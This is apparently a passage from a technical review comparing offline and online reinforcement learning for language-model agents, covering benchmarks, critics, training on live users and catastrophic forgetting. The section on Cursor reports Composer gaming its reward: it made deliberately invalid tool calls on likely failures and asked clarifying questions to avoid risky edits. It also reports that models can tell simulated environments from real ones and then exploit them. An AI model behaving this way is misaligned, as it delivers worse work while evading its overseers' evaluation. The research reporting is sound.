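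None of the main comparisons above equalised compute. Swamy and colleagues generated 25 answers for every pair they trained on, and Li gave each online job two GPUs and each offline job one. Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates therefore leaves out the compute used for generation. The timed comparison of Future Policy Approximation with DAPO, described earlier, included generation time, and the offline method still reached a similar score far sooner. That is a large advantage for a developer with little compute, but the time taken to reach a given score does not show which method would score higher if both kept training.

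## What changes in conversations and tasks of many turns?

When a model writes an answer by itself, adding a given token always leads to the same next state. In a conversation, another party replies, and the reply can vary. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, faces the same uncertainty, because a page may fail to load or a search may return new results. If $o$ is the reply to a turn $a$, the value of that turn is an average over all possible replies:

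$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s,a,o)\,\big]$$

A single episode shows only one reply. Suppose offering a discount leads to a sale 60% of the time and refusing one leads to a sale 40% of the time. If a developer tries each once, the discount does better only 36% of the time. The results are the same 48% of the time, and refusing does better the other 16%.

In a task of many turns, the turn that decided the outcome may lie far back, such as an early question that revealed a customer's budget. More episodes would help identify it, but each one may need a person, a website or a simulator. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBrew* that practising on live services costs money, runs into rate limits and can irreversibly damage real data. Logged episodes can be reused without running new ones, and a critic trained on many of them can estimate the value of a single turn.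 The case for using logged episodes and a critic together is therefore strongest in tasks of many turns.

### Joining parts of different episodes

A log may contain every step of a good solution without containing the solution itself. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, use the term trajectory stitching for joining the good actions of several flawed episodes into a better one. Suppose an agent has to get from the bedroom to the kitchen, and the log holds two episodes:

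| Episode | Rooms visited | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | bedroom, hall, bathroom, then time runs out | 0 |
| B | hall, kitchen | 1 |

Filtered fine-tuning keeps only episode B, so the model gets no example of what to do in the bedroom. A critic that learns from actual scores does no better, because it gives the move from the bedroom to the hall a value of 0. Q-learning succeeds because it learns from episode B that going from the hall to the kitchen is worth 1. Its target for moving from the bedroom to the hall is the discounted value of the best next move, which is 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

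The Decision Transformer, another offline method, trains the model on all episodes, each labeled with its score, and then prompts it with the highest score when it is in use. Here, its only training example from the bedroom is labeled 0. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training can't stitch in general.

Stitching requires two episodes to pass through the same situation. A hall, for example, is the same wherever the agent came from, so a critic can learn to ignore the earlier text. Conversations rarely overlap in this way. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) suspect that dialogue text forms a tree whose branches never meet again, which would make stitching impossible.

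### LMRL-Gym

Abdulhai and colleagues built LMRL-Gym, a benchmark of eight tasks, partly to test stitching. They divided a maze into three parts and confined each logged episode to one of them, so no episode led all the way from the start to the goal. Only 11% of the 1,240 episodes succeeded, and those began in the same part as the goal.

The experiments used GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The Monte Carlo critic learned from actual scores, while ILQL also bootstrapped from its own value estimates. PPO, the online method, was limited to 100,000 samples. Two tasks had a second version that hid the agent's location. Returns were scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible, 50 is the dataset's average and 100 is the highest possible.

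| Task | Fine-tuning on all data | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo critic | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House navigation | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
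| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

The Guess My City row seems to use a different scale, since the raw returns put all five methods above the dataset average. The methods rank in the same order either way.

ILQL played almost perfectly in the ordinary maze, where every move loses one point, with an average loss of 7.0 points against 6.8 for the best possible play and 37.7 for PPO. However, PPO's training was unstable, and its performance sometimes rose and then collapsed, mostly in the maze. Abdulhai and colleagues could not find the cause, and they suggest that PPO may also have needed more samples. In a version of the maze without language, Q-learning found the best route both online and offline, so the difficulty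 came from training a language model rather than from the maze.

PPO won 88% of its chess endgames, compared with 69% for the Monte Carlo critic and 57% for ILQL. About 93% of the positions in the log were unique, so there were probably few shared positions where parts of different games could be combined. Fine-tuning on filtered games did worse than fine-tuning on all of them. For full games of chess, Abdulhai and colleagues attribute a similar result to a mismatch between the positions in won games and those the model reaches in its own play.

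They also tested whether PPO's advantage came simply from better data, by fine-tuning the imitation model on games that PPO had played during training. Even with games from only the last ten rounds, the fine-tuned model won just 41%. In Sheng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, supervised training on the last online batch nearly matched the online model. One possible reason is that an imperfect copy of the PPO model soon makes a mistake that the PPO model wouldn't make, and the training data then has no example of how to continue.

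The Monte Carlo critic did better than ILQL on all three dialogue tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this is because bootstrapping, which ILQL uses, is harder to scale to complex text. Another reason may be that conversations offer fewer chances to stitch together good parts of different trajectories, as Sodhi and colleagues suspect.

Sodhi and colleagues compared offline methods with PPO on customer-service and booking conversations. The reward was 1 if the model's reply was close enough to the human one, by an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise. The table shows average rewards for a model with 82 million parameters.

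| Dataset | Starting model | Decision Transformer | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (retail customer service) | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.274 |
| MultiWoz (hotels, trains, restaurants) | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.147 |
| TaskMaster-3 (film tickets) | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.452 |

PPO also took 1.95 hours per pass through the data, compared with 1.24 for the Decision Transformer and 0.48 for filtered fine-tuning. But fresh data can still help. When Sodhi and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer new samples after each pass, it ended up performing better than the version trained on fixed data. Each reward covered a single reply, so the experiment didn't test whether any method could plan across a conversation.

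### Critics that judge whole turns

If a conversation has ten turns of 100 tokens each, a token-level critic needs a chain of 1,000 backups to carry the final reward to the start. A critic that treats each turn as one action needs ten. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, combined a critic of this kind with a policy that still writes token by token. The critic has two parts, which learn from logged turns by moving towards these targets:

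$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $a$ is a complete turn and $s'$ is the conversation after the reply. The second target needs new turns from the current policy but no replies to them, so the model can generate them without contacting a user or a website. A policy-gradient step then updates the policy, using each turn's advantage for every token in that turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) makes the same change to PPO, on the grounds that token-level values don't match the structure of the task and make the critic harder to train.

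On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Hong and colleagues found that an offline version of ArCHer scored 0.57, only slightly above supervised fine-tuning (0.55) and below their own Q-SFT (0.63).

A turn-level critic did much better at controlling phones. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to operate an Android phone from screenshots by tapping and typing. They first trained a vision-language model to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen. They then froze this model and trained a small critic on its internal features, so bootstrapping affected only about 1% of the parameters. To improve the policy, they sampled 16 actions at each logged screen and trained the agent to imitate the one the critic rated highest, if its advantage was positive.

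On web shopping tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 58.0% of the time, while the agent that had produced the log succeeded 25.0% of the time. Removing parts of the method lowered the result:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.0% |
| Critic trained on actual scores, no bootstrapping | 37.5% |
| Critic without the screen-change training | 31.9% |
| Policy trained by policy gradient | 37.5% |
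| Policy trained by advantage weighting | 19.4% |

Bootstrapping therefore added 20 points here, although it had reduced performance in LMRL-Gym's dialogues. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between their two critics to noise in the actual scores, which depend on everything that happens later in the episode. Similar screens also recur often in phone tasks, which makes stitching possible. The frozen features may have prevented the instability that often affects bootstrapping in large models.

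### From logs to live practice

Digi-Q's main comparison was with DigiRL, an earlier method from the same group that trains on logged data and then continues online. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging whether each task had succeeded. Its critics learn from actual outcomes and select which logged actions to imitate. The offline runs had all of their roughly 1,500 episodes from the start, while the runs that continued online started with 500 and collected the other 1,000 during training.

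| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, offline | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL, offline | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, offline then online | 61.5 | 57.8 |
| DigiRL, offline then online | 71.9 | 67.2 |

Fresh episodes added 9 to 21 points with about the same total amount of data. Some of this gain may come from changes to the websites, because the logged data was out of date when the online runs began. In a separate test, the group froze a trained agent and tried it several days later. Its performance gradually declined as sites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training held steady.

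Collecting the episodes was the slowest part. With 64 processors running phone emulators, the system completed 1.74 episodes a minute, so 1,000 episodes would take nearly ten hours.

Digi-Q later came close to the online results using only logged data. In the newer tests, it scored 71.2 on general tasks and 58.0 on shopping, compared with 74.5 and 57.3 for DigiRL with online training and 59.0 and 47.6 for offline DigiRL. A better critic can apparently replace much of the online training, although the two methods used different amounts of data and each test had only 96 tasks. DigiRL's online shopping score was also about 10 points lower than in the original tests, probably in part because some shopping sites had started blocking agents.

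### Using failed episodes without a critic

In AgentBrew, Lyu and colleagues get more use out of logged episodes by changing the task descriptions. A language model reads the tool calls and their results, then writes a new instruction that fits what the agent achieved. For example, if an agent was asked to create a page and add three entries but only created the page, the failed episode becomes a successful example of the task "create a page".

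AgentBrew then gives each step credit for how much it helps a frozen model predict the new instruction:

$$w_t = \log \frac{p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{steps up to } t)}{p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{steps before } t)}$$

The method sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the largest in each episode is 2. It then uses the results as weights in an ordinary fine-tuning loss, so credits of 3, 0, −0.5 and 1.5 become weights of 2, 0, 0 and 1. The method learns from useful parts of failed episodes, but it doesn't join them into longer solutions.

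In AgentBrew, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on one batch of its own episodes with GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL, without a verifier. Average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 10.3% after fine-tuning on all the episodes and 12.3% after fine-tuning on only those that a language model judged successful. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 28, 28 and 21 tasks, so AgentBrew solved roughly eight more tasks than the starting model. The researchers did not include an online run for comparison.

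### What an agent learns from its own mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to see what online practice adds. They compared the trained model with the starting model at the same points in each task. The trained model chose the better action at only 46.8% of points in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game with holes to avoid.

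The result reversed when a wrong action was inserted just before the comparison. The trained model then chose better 67.3% of the time in the programming task and 65.7% in the game. After these errors, it finished the programming task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. DigiRL's largest and most consistent improvement was also in recovering from mistakes. Logs of expert work contain few recoveries, which may explain why agents that only imitate experts get stuck. Logs of the agent's own attempts contain more.

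Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage of online training shrank under a tight turn limit and sometimes reversed. Accurate scores for each step helped in FrozenLake, where Zhu and colleagues could calculate them exactly. On a tool-call benchmark without such scores, PPO did no better than GRPO under tight limits, despite having a critic. Varying the turn limit during training improved results at every limit.

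Adding expert episodes to online training might combine the benefits of both, but researchers have tested this mainly on single-turn tasks such as mathematics, according to *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026).

### Training on live users

A company with enough users can train online on their reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, first did this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

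$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its programming agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company reports that each cycle takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The short cycle keeps the data almost on-policy,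 but the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch.

The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In a policy gradient, discarding a session has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, so these sessions avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

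Composer later started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to discover with live users, who complain when they don't get what they want. But those users have to put up with the faulty behaviour until someone corrects it.

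### Simulators and logs

A simulator makes online training much cheaper and can restart from any point. It works best when it only has to imitate a machine, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. For this reason, Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments.

Even a good copy of a machine can differ from the real one in ways a model can exploit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get more reward.

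Simulated people are easier to exploit than real ones. LMRL-Gym's dialogue partners are language models, and in one sample conversation a car buyer with a firm limit of $10,000 agrees to pay $15,000 after the seller does little except repeat the price. A seller trained online against this buyer could learn to keep repeating its price. The negotiating agent of Lewis and colleagues similarly did well against its simulated partner but not against people. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that simulated replies can differ greatly from human ones, and they intend the benchmark for comparing algorithms, not for judging how well a model talks to people.

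A log of real conversations contains people's actual replies, and a model can't manipulate people who have already answered. But the log doesn't show how they would have answered something else, and logs of websites soon go out of date. A log produced by a simulator, as in LMRL-Gym's dialogue tasks, is also no more realistic than the simulator.

A developer who trains an agent offline still has to test the finished agent with real people, real services or a simulation of them, because the training loss is a poor guide to how well the agent will act.

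## Which changes more of the original model?

Training a model for one task can damage abilities it already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In most experiments, online reinforcement learning causes less of it than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, for a similar gain on the new task. Few of these experiments include offline methods that also learn from bad answers, so there is less evidence about those methods.

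In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The online runs for the language models used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For the fine-tuning runs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language models, and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

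Forgetting depends heavily on training settings, so the comparison drew on dozens of models trained with each method and used only the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. With GRPO, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With fine-tuning, the old scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss of old abilities.

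*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for fine-tuning. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

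| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

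Some of these losses may reflect a new way of answering rather than lost ability. A likely example is the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, which fell from 41.6% to zero after fine-tuning on Countdown. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had changed more than the format of the answers.

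### A prompt with two correct answers

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 + 5?" and a verifier accepts both "12" and "a dozen". The starting model writes "12" 40% of the time, "a dozen" 0.1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise.

An online learner mostly samples "12", so that is the answer it mostly reinforces. In the ideal case, training removes the wrong answers and keeps the two correct ones, "12" and "a dozen", in their original ratio of 400 to 1. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.9 nats. If an offline dataset always gives the answer as "a dozen", fine-tuning makes that answer almost certain, and the divergence is 6.9 nats. Both models now answer correctly, but the second has also lost the correct answer that the starting model usually gave.

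The first update already shows the difference. If each answer has its own raw score, fine-tuning raises the score of "a dozen" with a strength of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The average on-policy push on an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, here 0.401. That gives 0.24 for "12" and 0.0006 for "a dozen". An on-policy update reweights answers the model already gives, while an offline update can pull it hard towards one it would hardly ever write. Had the dataset's author preferred "12", fine-tuning would have moved the model only 0.9 nats.

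Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. The policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which those of a neural network generally do not.

A harmless preference for "a dozen" can still affect other tasks, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple classifier. Even when every demonstration is correct, fitting the demonstrations' style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt what the classifier learned earlier. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally, so it avoids this disruption if the classifier starts without a preference.

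### On-policy data or wrong answers?

GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also makes wrong answers less likely, and either could explain why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately on the chemistry task. Their "1-0 REINFORCE" is in effect fine-tuning on the model's own fresh answers, filtered to keep only the correct ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, learned offline from pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

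| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | 1-0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| **Offline** | Supervised fine-tuning: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

The on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. This suggests that on-policy data caused the difference, but the offline answers were written by other models, so it's unclear whether the age of the data or its source was responsible.

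Chen and colleagues did separate them, by fine-tuning models on correct answers that the starting model itself had generated. Forgetting was still severe. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on general knowledge, compared with 28.9 when it was trained on the larger model's answers. But when the models generated new answers at the start of each epoch, there was little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. Refreshing the answers a few times can apparently protect old abilities as well as provide most of the gain in accuracy.

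Training on a fixed dataset can also limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues saved the answers from a GRPO run and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between gains and forgetting by fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with it. Both studies needed an online run first to produce the answers.

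The KL penalty was not the main protection against forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO and found a similar trade-off between learning the new task and losing other abilities, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE also kept those losses low, although it learned less.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

To study forgetting over hundreds of runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network trained to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any label with the right parity as correct, and measured what it forgot about clothing. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence on the new task along the same curve for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language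 models, the divergence explained 71%. These figures use the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the divergence in the usual direction.

They then calculated which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the training target affects forgetting more than the algorithm does.

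Chen and colleagues found a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. One Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 after fine-tuning on its own general knowledge answers but lost 14.0 points. A Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a reason for such exceptions. Forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old tasks, and the divergence on the new task reflects this only if the tasks are similar enough. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

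$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With $B = 1$ and $H = 1{,}000$, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees a loss of at most 22 points. At 0.002 nats, the limit guarantees nothing.

They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes images as well as text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks, one after another. The second column of the table averages the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, and the third averages the accuracy on all five after training on the last one.

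| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | not reported |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Models trained with online reinforcement learning forgot less than fine-tuned models, but they still forgot a lot. The KL penalty, which applies only to the current task, did not consistently improve final accuracy across model sizes. CPO, the paper's own method, is also online. It penalises changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks.

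### How much is due to the learning rate?

The strongest evidence against a special role for on-policy data comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), who trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Either the student or the teacher generated the training texts, and the other settings stayed the same. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model generated the texts. The best accuracy on the new tasks was also nearly equal, at 72% with the student's texts and 73% with the teacher's.

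This result is compatible with the example of "12" and "a dozen". The student had to match the teacher's probability for every token, so training could pull it towards tokens it rarely used, even in texts it had written itself. Reinforcement learning only reweights the answers the model samples. However, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which used a teacher derived from the model itself, reports more forgetting after fine-tuning on the teacher's successful programs than after on-policy learning from the same teacher.

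The learning rate probably explains some of the gap in other comparisons. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that higher rates could help Llama-3.1-8B learn more from fine-tuning but made it substantially worse elsewhere. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried five rates for each method with the language models. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate for fine-tuning on the starting model's answers from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

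### Safety behaviour learned earlier

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests before others adapt it to new tasks. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen models before and after training on mathematics or programming, using five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with a verifier and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. There were exceptions, such as on the largest set, where reinforcement learning raised the share for the 32-billion-parameter chat model from 9.9% to 15.7%. Two public fine-tuned versions of that model still had higher shares, at 27.5% and 50.3%.

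Their explanation again relies on reweighting. If correctness and safety are unrelated across the starting model's ways of answering, favouring the correct ones does not change the share of safe answers.

The same mechanism preserves bad behaviour, so staying close to the original model is not an advantage when that model often gives harmful answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest set before training and 52.6% after GRPO. On prompts about physical safety, the share rose from 76% to 78%.

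In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues tested four chat models on 15 aspects of behaviour, from truthfulness to accepting shutdown. Training on mathematics or programming shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 points with fine-tuning and 1.53 with GRPO. The shifts after fine-tuning were improvements almost as often as deteriorations, so drift does not always mean damage. On two of the models, adding a strong KL penalty to fine-tuning cut the drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but it could also undo improvements.

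Larger models may lose less of their safety and helpfulness as fine-tuning moves them away from their starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found smaller declines in both in larger models. But Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between new and old abilities at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### When online training moves far

A very small divergence can mean that the model has learned nothing. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), the KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful reinforcement learning run on school mathematics, but reached only 0.003 in an unsuccessful run on harder problems.

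Online training can also move a model a long way when the new behaviour is far from the old. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as that distance grew. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem in long runs, over-optimisation, where divergence from the original model grows without limit and test scores typically fall between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a stronger KL penalty or stopping earlier.

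Penalising divergence from the original model can hinder further learning. When gains stalled and divergence from the reference model jumped during its long runs, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) replaced the reference with a newer copy of the policy and reset the optimiser. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a penalty towards the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly late in training, so it used the best checkpoint so far as the reference. Moving references like these, and like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, don't keep the policy near the original model.

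Developers who train on several goals in turn face the same drift. The reports on the models *GLM-5* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe earlier abilities declining over successive stages of reinforcement learning. Both teams added a stage of on-policy distillation to recover those abilities, using their own earlier checkpoints as teachers.
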